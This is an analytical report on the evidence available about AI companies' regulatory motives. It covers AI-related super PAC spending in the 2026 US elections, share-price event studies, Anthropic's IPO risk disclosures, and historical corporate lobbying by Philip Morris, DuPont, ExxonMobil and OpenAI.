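Far more money went into the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks with opposite aims dominated the contest over AI.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to oppose its critics and support its allies.

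Public First wants stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it a few months later (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). By late September its fundraising arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026).

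Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit associated with the network and stipulated that none of it could pay for election work. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for other costs and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Both networks have an arm for each party. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The public record of who paid for the contest is therefore incomplete. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to fight state AI regulation.

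### Why the published totals differ

News reports give very different totals for AI money in these elections because they differ in whether they count donations or spending, and in whether they rely on official filings or the groups' own statements. The largest total, in the opening of *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds up donations to groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate. The spending figures for the two networks come from a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit republished after the election.

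| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Election spending by the crypto and AI industries | White |
| Over $180 million | Donations by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't name donors | Campaign Legal Center |
| $125 million | Money raised by the whole Leading the Future network, by its own account | HR NEWS |
| $50.3 million | Money raised directly by Leading the Future's main committee, from its official filing | HR NEWS |
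| $80 million | Money raised by Public First Action by late September | Scripps News |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's election spending | NDTV Profit |
| Over $63 million | Public First's election spending, by its own account | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending in primaries | Sledge |

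The two networks spent a total of $117 million, well above the $79 million in Stan's report. Public First's own figure may include advertising and other work that it didn't have to report as support for a candidate.

On these figures, Public First outspent Leading the Future in the elections. That contradicts Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that wants more controls on AI, who told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Nobody can check his claim for lobbying, because companies don't disclose which side they take.

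### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was over the House seat for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary, and Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025. He was far from the front of the field at the time, and the attack raised his profile, according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

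Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Sledge's count from election records is slightly lower, at $21.3 million for the two groups together, or 42% of everything they spent in primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

Leading the Future could claim a victory, but it is hard to say what it gained, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. The attack may have been aimed at other legislators. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told WIRED that the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers into staying away from AI safety. If so, success would mean that lawmakers did not introduce bills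 they otherwise would have, which is almost impossible to measure.

Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the fight. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

### The November results

After the primaries, both networks mostly withdrew. According to Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

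Campaign-finance experts who spoke to Sledge thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future itself considered money more effective in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Unpopularity alone doesn't explain the pattern very well, because Public First also pulled back, even though it was campaigning for stricter rules that most voters wanted. But candidates may have been wary of any money from an AI company, whatever the group spending it stood for.

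In the largest exception, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham, a Republican, keep a Senate seat in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans the network backed in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 AI act. Several Republicans it supported lost. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so a Republican's loss is weak evidence about the effect of either network's spending.

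### Why win rates don't measure influence

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races still undecided. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races (59%). The higher win rate does not necessarily mean that Leading the Future's money worked better.

To see why this doesn't follow, suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help, and 8 who each have a 40% chance. Even if its money changed nothing, we would expect about 38 wins from the first group and 3 from the second, or 41 out of 48. Now suppose a second network backs 17 candidates who each have a 50% chance without its help. We would expect 8.5 wins, so if 10 of them win, the network's money may have gained one or two seats. It may also have gained none, since 10 or more would win by chance about 31% of the time.

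Those probabilities are invented, but the real pattern looks similar. White describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which industry groups give fairly small sums to near-certain winners. This earns goodwill and raises the group's win rate. According to White's election-night tally in *Election results*, crypto and AI super PACs got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. But 28% of their money went to losing sides, so they look much less successful when measured by dollars instead of candidates.

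A better measure would compare each result with a forecast made before the money was spent. Even that would measure only influence over who won, and winners may not support the policies their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries in the House races, has called for "federal guardrails". The network's first advertisement for a candidate in Texas didn't mention AI, so it can't have led his supporters to vote for the network's AI policy.

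Blocking a federal law also takes far fewer allies in Congress than passing one. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. This helps Leading the Future, which wants to prevent strict federal rules, more than Public First, which wants to enact them. But Leading the Future also wants a federal law that overrides state laws, and it faces the same obstacles as Public First in passing one.

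The most informative evidence will come from votes and amendments in the new Congress. If legislators who received money from a network change their position on AI, and similar legislators who received none do not, that would suggest the money had an effect, although the network may have chosen people who were about to change their minds anyway.

### What a donation reveals about a developer

By late September, Anthropic had given Public First about $40 million, roughly seven times what it had spent on federal lobbying that year. These gifts are better evidence than an endorsement that Anthropic cares about the outcome, because an endorsement costs almost nothing by comparison.

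Spending is weaker evidence of why a developer supports or opposes a law. For a developer that would gain $2 billion from a law, a $40 million gift pays for itself if it raises the chance of that law by more than two percentage points. A company with no financial stake might give the same amount because it feared a catastrophe. The Campaign Legal Center puts Anthropic's value at close to $1 trillion, so $40 million is about 0.004% of that. It would be a very large sum for most advocacy groups, but Anthropic can easily afford it.

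Anthropic may also have been responding to a competitor. Public First's founders set it up to counter Leading the Future, whose donors included the president of a rival company. A developer might donate to stop a rival from gaining more goodwill in Congress than it had, even if it cared little about the rules themselves. This would explain why Anthropic donated after Leading the Future had started running advertisements, but so would a sincere worry that the other side was about to win.

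The competitive explanation fits Public First's choice of candidates less well. Anthropic's policy chief had criticised Bores's RAISE Act, and the company had refused to support Wiener's SB 1047 as first written. Yet the network it helped to fund spent about $15 million on Bores and helped elect Wiener. Supporting them would be an odd choice if Anthropic only wanted mild rules that suited its business. This is limited evidence of Anthropic's motives, though, because Public First picked the candidates and Anthropic had barred the use of its own money on elections.

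Brockman's donation is weaker evidence of OpenAI's position than Anthropic's donation is of Anthropic's, because he gave his own money. His employees' objections show that he didn't speak for all of them. In September OpenAI said it could support compulsory audits, which is in tension with Leading the Future's preference for light regulation, although both wanted federal rules to override state ones. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the Brockmans gave $50 million in total to political causes, mainly Republican campaigns. Some of that money may have been meant more to build good relations with the party in power than to influence any AI bill.

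The gift is still relevant because Brockman helps run OpenAI and its profits affect his wealth. A company can also benefit from an executive's donation while denying that it took a side. It is fairest to record the gift as Brockman's position, then look for a decision by OpenAI itself that is consistent with it or contradicts it.

Analysts should also distinguish Anthropic's political spending from that of its executives and employees. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First, while the $40 million came from Anthropic. Anthropic set up a committee called AnthroPAC in April 2026 to donate directly to candidates of both parties, but its funding comes from voluntary employee contributions, capped at $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

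Donations to candidates in safe seats are the least informative about which policies a developer wants. A candidate who is certain to win doesn't need the help, so the donor is probably paying for a friendly hearing later. A developer would find that useful whether it wanted strict rules or none.

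## Investors: share prices and securities filings

A donation shows that a developer cares about the outcome of a vote, but not how much money it could gain or lose. Share prices can sometimes be used to estimate that amount, because investors lose money if they misjudge how a law will affect a company's profits.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates what an announcement was worth to a company from the unexpected movement of its share price. Suppose a legislature unexpectedly publishes a bill that would require yearly audits of frontier developers, and one listed developer is worth $200 billion. The analyst first works out how its shares normally move with the market. Say that over the previous 120 trading days they gained 0.02% a day, plus 1.5% for every 1% that the market rose. Then

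expected return = 0.02% + 1.5 × market return

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. The analyst adds up the abnormal returns over an event window, usually a few days around the announcement, to allow for leaks and slow reactions.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the bill | 0.4% | 0.62% | 0.70% | 0.08% |
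| Day of the bill | −1.0% | −1.48% | 0.60% | 2.08% |
| Day after the bill | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.50% | 0.18% |

The total is 2.34%, so investors seem to think the bill makes the developer about $4.7 billion more valuable. But share prices also move for no obvious reason. If the abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1% on ordinary days, the three-day total has a standard deviation of √3 × 1%, or about 1.7%. A swing of 2.34% or more in either direction would happen by chance about 18% of the time. Researchers therefore average over many companies or many events.

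This method estimates the company's interest as investors see it, so it doesn't require knowing why the developer's chief executive supported or fought the bill. Comparing companies can also help explain where a gain comes from. If the bill works by raising rivals' costs, the developer's shares should rise and its rivals' shares should fall. If it frees the whole industry from a race, they should all rise. But the shares of all the listed developers would also rise if the bill kept out newcomers, and the two explanations are hard to distinguish because most newcomers have no share price that could fall.

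Share prices react only to news, so they already reflect what investors expected of a bill. If a law would cost a company $10 billion and an announcement raises the law's chance of passing from 60% to 80%, the company's value should fall by $2 billion. An analyst who took that fall as the full cost of the law would underestimate it by a factor of five.

### The first draft of the EU's AI Act

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper published in August 2026, applies this method to the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act. Companies that had a deeper presence in the EU and were also hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns around the announcement. The researchers conclude that investors value "jurisdictional capital", meaning experience of the EU's regulatory environment that makes new rules easier to handle.

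The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, and for companies with a stable, concentrated EU presence or earlier compliance experience. Company size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain it. These details matter because investors might simply have liked European companies with AI plans that week. If so, we would have less reason to expect the effect to be biggest where the new rules would be hardest to follow.

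This is good evidence that one rule can cost some companies less than others, and that investors notice. It doesn't show that any company gained from the proposal. If experienced companies lost 0.5% and inexperienced ones lost 1.5%, the experienced ones would still have earned "higher returns". The researchers also found that AI-expanding companies with deep EU roots later earned a larger share of their revenue there when their peers had weaker roots. This is consistent with a competitive advantage, but the EU's share of a company's revenue can also rise because its sales elsewhere fall.

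The study depends on a single announcement, so other news that affected the same kind of company in the same week could distort the result. Investors also had plenty of warning. *The EU's First Mover Advantage* (Kirch, Pearce and Dayanim, 2021), a law firm's note from that week, describes the discussions before the proposal as "seemingly interminable".

The bigger difficulty in applying the share-price result to frontier developers is that it mostly concerns rules on how AI is used. The 2021 draft sorted AI into prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk categories, as ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) describes. These categories depend largely on how someone uses an AI system, and the separate duties on general-purpose models came later. A developer with years of practice writing safety frameworks may have a similar advantage under SB 53, but a study of the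 2021 draft can't show whether it does.

### Other evidence from share prices

Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, studied 526 AI-related announcements that companies in the STOXX Europe 600 share index made between 2015 and 2024. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.176%, or a loss of €88 million for a company worth €50 billion. Investors reacted less badly after the release of ChatGPT, and when a company named a specific technology or worked with AI specialists. References to EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference.

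This result and the IMF paper's can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. One looked at news about a law, and the other at companies mentioning the law in news about themselves. By the time a company mentions the AI Act, its investors have probably heard of it. The Act also hadn't even been proposed during the first six years of the sample, so few announcements can have mentioned it and a modest effect would have been easy to miss. One advantage of the European announcements is that they fell on many different dates, so unrelated news should mostly average out.

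A third study suggests that investors care about AI policy in general. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to build daily measures of four kinds of AI-risk news. Shen then tested whether shares that tended to rise with each kind of news earned higher average returns. Only the measure labelled "misinformation" gave a reliable result. Buying the shares most sensitive to it and selling the least sensitive earned about half a percent a month more than standard models predict.

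Despite the label, that measure peaked mainly when the newspaper covered AI policy, including the AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary commitments by companies. Shen takes a rise in it as a sign that policy has become clearer, and finds that the most sensitive companies also invest more. A company with large investment plans might then want a clear rule almost regardless of its content. I put less weight on this interpretation than on the returns, because newspapers also write a lot about policy when it is chaotic. The measure also mixes strict laws with voluntary promises, and none of the four measures covers failures of AI systems themselves, although preventing those failures is a large part of the purpose of frontier rules.

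### Developers without a share price

Anthropic had no share price until November 19, 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that it had not decided on the timing. So neither company had a share price when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, or when Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act.

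Trahan released her outline of a stricter version on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares opened at $111.50, up from the offering price of $83. Nobody could separate the outline's effect on the price from the effect of excitement about the listing, and there was no trading history from which to calculate an expected return.

With the 120 days of prices used in the example, an event study of Anthropic would first be possible around the middle of May 2027. A 180-day restriction on share sales by most existing holders ends at about the same time, which could itself move the price. Before the listing, prediction markets offer a rough substitute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* used them to estimate that news of the company's third-quarter revenue had reduced its value by about 4%. An analyst could try the same with news about a bill.

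Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were publicly traded throughout, but most of their income comes from other business. A rule that cost a $3 trillion company $3 billion would reduce its value by 0.1%, which ordinary daily movements would hide. Google and Amazon also each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so a law that hurt Google's own models could still help Google if Anthropic gained from it.

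Even a perfect estimate would show only what shareholders gain or lose, and Anthropic's shareholders don't control the company. Its seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. The company could therefore support a law that investors expected to reduce profits. If the share price fell on news that the law was likely to pass, and Anthropic kept supporting it, its support would be a costly signal of a kind that outsiders have never been able to observe from the company.

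### Risk sections and the law

Before an American company first sells shares to the public, it must file a form called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue if the form contains a false statement about something important or is misleading because it leaves out facts. A company's blog post about a bill seldom carries a similar legal risk, so the S-1 deserves more trust on matters of fact.

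The section on risks needs more careful reading, because a company that omits a risk may be sued if it materialises, while one that lists a hundred risks that never materialise usually loses very little. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that long lists are common. A warning about new regulation therefore doesn't show that the company thinks regulation is likely or would oppose it. A risk section also has no natural place to say that a law might be good for business.

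Anthropic's filing of October 26, 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them when it listed in June. Readers disagreed about the tone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls Anthropic's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company going public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since lawyers want every risk listed and the people selling the shares want investors to stay calm.

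### What Anthropic told investors about regulation

Some of the warnings would apply to almost any AI company. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says that AI laws are changing quickly across jurisdictions, which creates uncertainty about developing and selling models, and that regulators could impose new requirements or charges on data centres.

Other warnings are less standard. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The Italian article *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) lists the consequences the company described: investigations, stricter enforcement than its competitors face, and worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions. Anthropic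 also acknowledged that it had supported political groups and said it expected to continue.

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What it has said in public |
|---|---|---|
| New AI laws | They create uncertainty and could limit its business | California should pass SB 53; Congress should require independent safety tests |
| Federal officials | They may single it out for its views | A judge should have to approve any order blocking a model (its draft bill) |
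| Accidents at other developers | They could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt it too | Rules should cover all the largest developers |
| Slowing down | Pacing needs the whole industry, on thezvi's reading | It will take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe |

The first row is less contradictory than it looks, because a company can want a particular law and still have to warn its investors that laws in general may cost it money. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington", and Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reports that it asked for compulsory tests. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, interprets the company's move from opposing SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53 as a sign that it prefers weak rules, but doesn't mention that it offered to support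 SB 1047 if legislators amended it.

The warning about federal officials fits the explanation that Anthropic wanted a judge in its draft bill because it distrusted the administration. The Pentagon ban followed Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Nolan reports that in August a district court found the government's actions retaliatory, but in September a divided appeals court let the company's designation as a national security risk stand. The dispute was about military uses of Claude, so it shows that Anthropic will accept harm to its business for some of its principles, but not that its support for frontier rules has harmed it.

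Like the Three Mile Island argument for compulsory insurance, the third row gives Anthropic a selfish reason to want safety rules for its competitors, whether or not it also fears the accident. The company said this in a document it can be sued over, and it has little apparent reason to invent it.

The last row contains the widest gap. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment" of its systems and not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will slow down only if they do too. He adds that the company expects to lose to them if it can't get AI to improve its own successors. Amodei's promise includes no date or test, so it would be hard to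 show that he had broken it.

OpenAI's confidential filing will become public at least 15 days before the company starts marketing its shares, and the same comparison will then be possible. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta publish a risk section every year. Because that section also has to cover risks to their advertising, software or cloud businesses, a change in its wording after a particular bill is introduced would be more informative than the wording itself.

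The figures in a filing can be more useful than the warnings. Anthropic reported $33.24 billion of revenue for the first nine months of 2026, so a yearly audit costing $5 million would barely affect its finances. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It must pay much of that regardless of how many customers it has. A law that delayed its next model while rivals released theirs could therefore do it serious financial harm.

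## Internal documents: what companies said in private

Executives are often franker with each other than in securities filings, which lawyers check before outsiders read them. When executives' memos, emails or private remarks become public, we can compare them with the company's public statements at the time and with what outsiders had guessed from its incentives. The best-documented cases come from tobacco, chemicals and oil, and there is much less evidence of this kind for AI.

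### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

In the late 1990s, cigarette makers, including Philip Morris, fought in court to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating their products. From 2000, Philip Morris instead lobbied hard for FDA regulation. Congress passed such a law in June 2009, and two rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, soon sued to void parts of it. Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, did not join the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Reynolds, Others Sue to Stop Parts of U.S. Tobacco Law* (2009).

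Some outsiders called the proposal the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it hard for a small brand to win customers from a big one. Analysts quoted by Oneindia (2007) thought Philip Morris supported it to protect its market share, reduce its legal risks and make regulation more predictable.

For *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), McDaniel and Malone searched internal files that Philip Morris had to release under a legal settlement. They found that the company was worried mainly about its poor image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. It hoped that regulation would make it look legitimate and help it with lawsuits. It also planned to divide public health groups, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005). In the company's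 own market research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

One of the files is a 23-page discussion paper from 1998 by Mark Berlind, a company lawyer. According to Landman, writing on the advocacy site PR Watch, Berlind worried that the FDA must ban any drug or device it doesn't find safe and effective, which could lead to "a new Prohibition". Berlind recommended a new law under which adults could go on smoking. The government would check that manufacturers weren't adding to the risks of smoking, and would keep smokers informed of those risks.

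Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) think, in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, that the internal paper shows Philip Morris expected such a law to shift liability from the company to the government. The company had reason to expect this, because the warning labels Congress required in 1965 had given cigarette makers a defence in court. The 2009 law bars the FDA from banning all cigarettes, requiring a prescription for them or reducing their nicotine to zero. It also exempts products already on the market in February 2007 from the approval that new ones need, which is the kind of clause Yandle advised looking for. The law's match with the company's wishes is fairly good evidence of influence, because health groups had negotiated the compromise with Philip Morris.

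The analysts were right about legal risk but didn't mention image or morale. McDaniel and Malone's summary of the company's motives doesn't include market share, which rivals stressed most. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law would have favoured the market leader, but that is their own inference from its market position.

According to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, Berlind himself gave a better clue as an Altria executive, when he said that supporting the legislation would strengthen Philip Morris's reputation as the most responsible cigarette maker. He stated this selfish reason openly to the shops that sold his company's products, and the archive largely confirms it.

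The files also show that a company's public position can lag behind its private thinking. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* describes a 1999 Philip Morris presentation that suggested working with regulators on unsettled questions, such as which components of smoke matter. The company was still fighting the FDA in court at the time. An analyst who coded its position that year as "oppose" would have been correct but learned little about what it was preparing to support.

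### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile lobbied against restrictions. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits, and in March 1988 it announced that it would phase out production.

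The company said it had followed the science. One of its officials, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives a more commercial account, based partly on interviews with DuPont officials. An American ban on CFCs in aerosols had left producers with too much capacity, and real prices stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, with fewer companies able to make them. But customers wouldn't pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

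Profit alone can't explain the timing of DuPont's change of position. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, yet DuPont cut its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. New reports had lowered the expected loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. Then British scientists found the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began a study, and they concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. One of them also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. The scientific, political and commercial reasons for a change had all become stronger within about a year, so we can't tell which of them would have been enough by itself.

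Bedsole's statement may be true. DuPont had understood the commercial case since 1986, so its executives had no need to discuss it again in one week of 1988.

A later dispute makes it easier to tell the motives apart. Some of DuPont's substitutes, called HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many of them, it resisted, telling Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. But by 1991 it accepted regulation of the most damaging HCFCs, so the evidence for a purely commercial motive is good but not conclusive.

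Some outside guesses about DuPont were wrong. Observers speculated that it had acted because its patents were expiring. Its officials denied this, and *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) shows in its chronology that CFC patents expired in the 1940s. European producers, who knew the business well, feared that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes, but Maxwell and Briscoe describe its progress as limited.

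DuPont also misjudged its own interest. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, and Congress taxed part of the profits from CFCs and restricted HCFCs. An analyst who used DuPont's actual profits to infer what it hoped to gain in 1986 would therefore have guessed too low. The experience can't have disappointed the company too much, since MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* describes DuPont backing a phase-out of HFCs, another group of coolants, 20 years later.

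### Climate rules that hurt rivals more

Private records exist for very few companies. In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), Kennard instead looks for a pattern in the public behaviour of thousands of companies.

In Kennard's model, two firms sell the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. Each firm then sells 4 units and earns 16. If a climate rule adds 1 to the first firm's cost per unit and 5 to its rival's, the first firm sells 5 units and earns 25, while the rival sells 1 unit and earns 1. But if the rule still adds 1 to the first firm's cost and only 1.5 to its rival's, the first firm earns about 14.7, less than it did with no rule. In general, a firm gains only if its own cost per unit rises by less than half as much as its rival's. It can gain without being dominant at the start and without its rival leaving the market.

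In 2009, for example, the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The aluminium producer Alcoa, which had contracts for hydroelectric power covering nearly 70% of its smelting, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda, whose only smelter ran on electricity generated mostly from coal, threatened to move to Mexico.

To test the idea more widely, Kennard collected data on 8,216 listed American firms, although missing data reduced the two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 firms. A firm counted as a supporter if it had both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Kennard then measured the share of each firm's competitors in places that relied heavily on coal for electricity, and the share in places with coal reserves. If either share was one standard deviation above average, the firm was about 70% more likely to support the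 bill. For example, if 2% of firms normally supported it, 3.4% of these firms would. The firm's own location made little difference.

Kennard calls these estimates purely correlational. Some supporters may also have expected the bill to pass and backed it to influence its contents, as Hacker and Pierson's "reluctant acquiescence" would suggest. That would help explain why companies supported a costly bill at all, but not why support was more common among firms whose rivals relied on coal. Kennard's result is therefore good evidence that harm to rivals matters across many firms, though it can't show that this motivated any particular firm.

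### ExxonMobil's carbon tax

From January 2009, ExxonMobil publicly favoured a tax on carbon emissions. At least two explanations fit its incentives. A carbon tax costs coal-fired power stations more than gas-fired ones, so a company that sells natural gas could win customers from coal. Or ExxonMobil might have supported the tax because it expected Congress never to pass it, in which case the company would never have to pay it and the endorsement might distract legislators from rules more likely to pass.

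In 2021 reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, posed as recruiters and secretly recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. McCoy said that a carbon tax wasn't going to happen and that supporting one gave the company a talking point. After the recording was published that June, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, said that McCoy's comments didn't represent the company's position and that it still supported a price on carbon.

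The recording and the company's spending both favour the second explanation. In 2018 the company pledged $1 million over two years to a campaign for a carbon tax, a tiny sum for a company of its size. But McCoy thought he was talking to people who might offer him a job, so he had a reason to sound shrewd. His remarks are evidence of how one senior lobbyist saw the policy, but the executives who adopted it 12 years earlier may have seen it differently.

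### OpenAI's paper to EU officials

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote about its best-known language model at the time, though it conceded that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. TIME obtained the paper through a freedom of information request. In *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) contrasted the paper with OpenAI's public calls for stronger rules. A month before the article was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested to a US Senate committee that the government license the most powerful models.

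OpenAI wanted duties to fall on risky uses rather than on its AI model, as Laufer and colleagues' theoretical model would predict. Microsoft and Google had already lobbied for the same thing, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023).

The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it first appears. Altman testified eight months after the paper, and by then ChatGPT had changed many people's view of the technology. Someone could also believe both that GPT-3 wasn't dangerous and that much stronger models would need a licence.

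It is harder to explain why OpenAI apparently suggested no alternative. In an account relayed by International Business Times, an anonymous European Commission official said OpenAI was worried about overregulation but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". A company that wanted special rules for the most powerful models had a good opportunity to propose them. This is only one official's recollection, and OpenAI may not yet have decided what it wanted.

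The draft the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out earlier language on general-purpose AI. The article suggests that OpenAI's lobbying worked, but Google and Microsoft wanted the same change, so we can't tell how much difference OpenAI made.

The paper is also limited as evidence about motives. OpenAI kept it from the public but wrote it to persuade officials, so it shows what the company asked for but not why. The same is true of the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026.

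### OpenAI's early emails

Emails between OpenAI's founders are closer to Philip Morris's internal files. The emails became public in November 2024 through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In May 2015 Altman proposed a new AI laboratory to Musk, reasoning that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He added that the laboratory would comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. A month later he proposed releasing a letter about regulation only once the laboratory was under way.

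The emails contain both a promise to support regulation and a wish to beat a competitor, and Altman may have meant both. Regulation might have slowed Google down while placing almost no burden on the laboratory, which had no products or revenue in 2015. People also tailor private messages to their audience, and Altman was writing to Musk, who had already called publicly for oversight of AI and whose help he wanted.

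The promise is poor evidence of what OpenAI wanted once it had a business to protect. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047. That could mean that its leaders had never been sincere, that commercial pressure had changed their minds, or that they thought this particular bill was bad.

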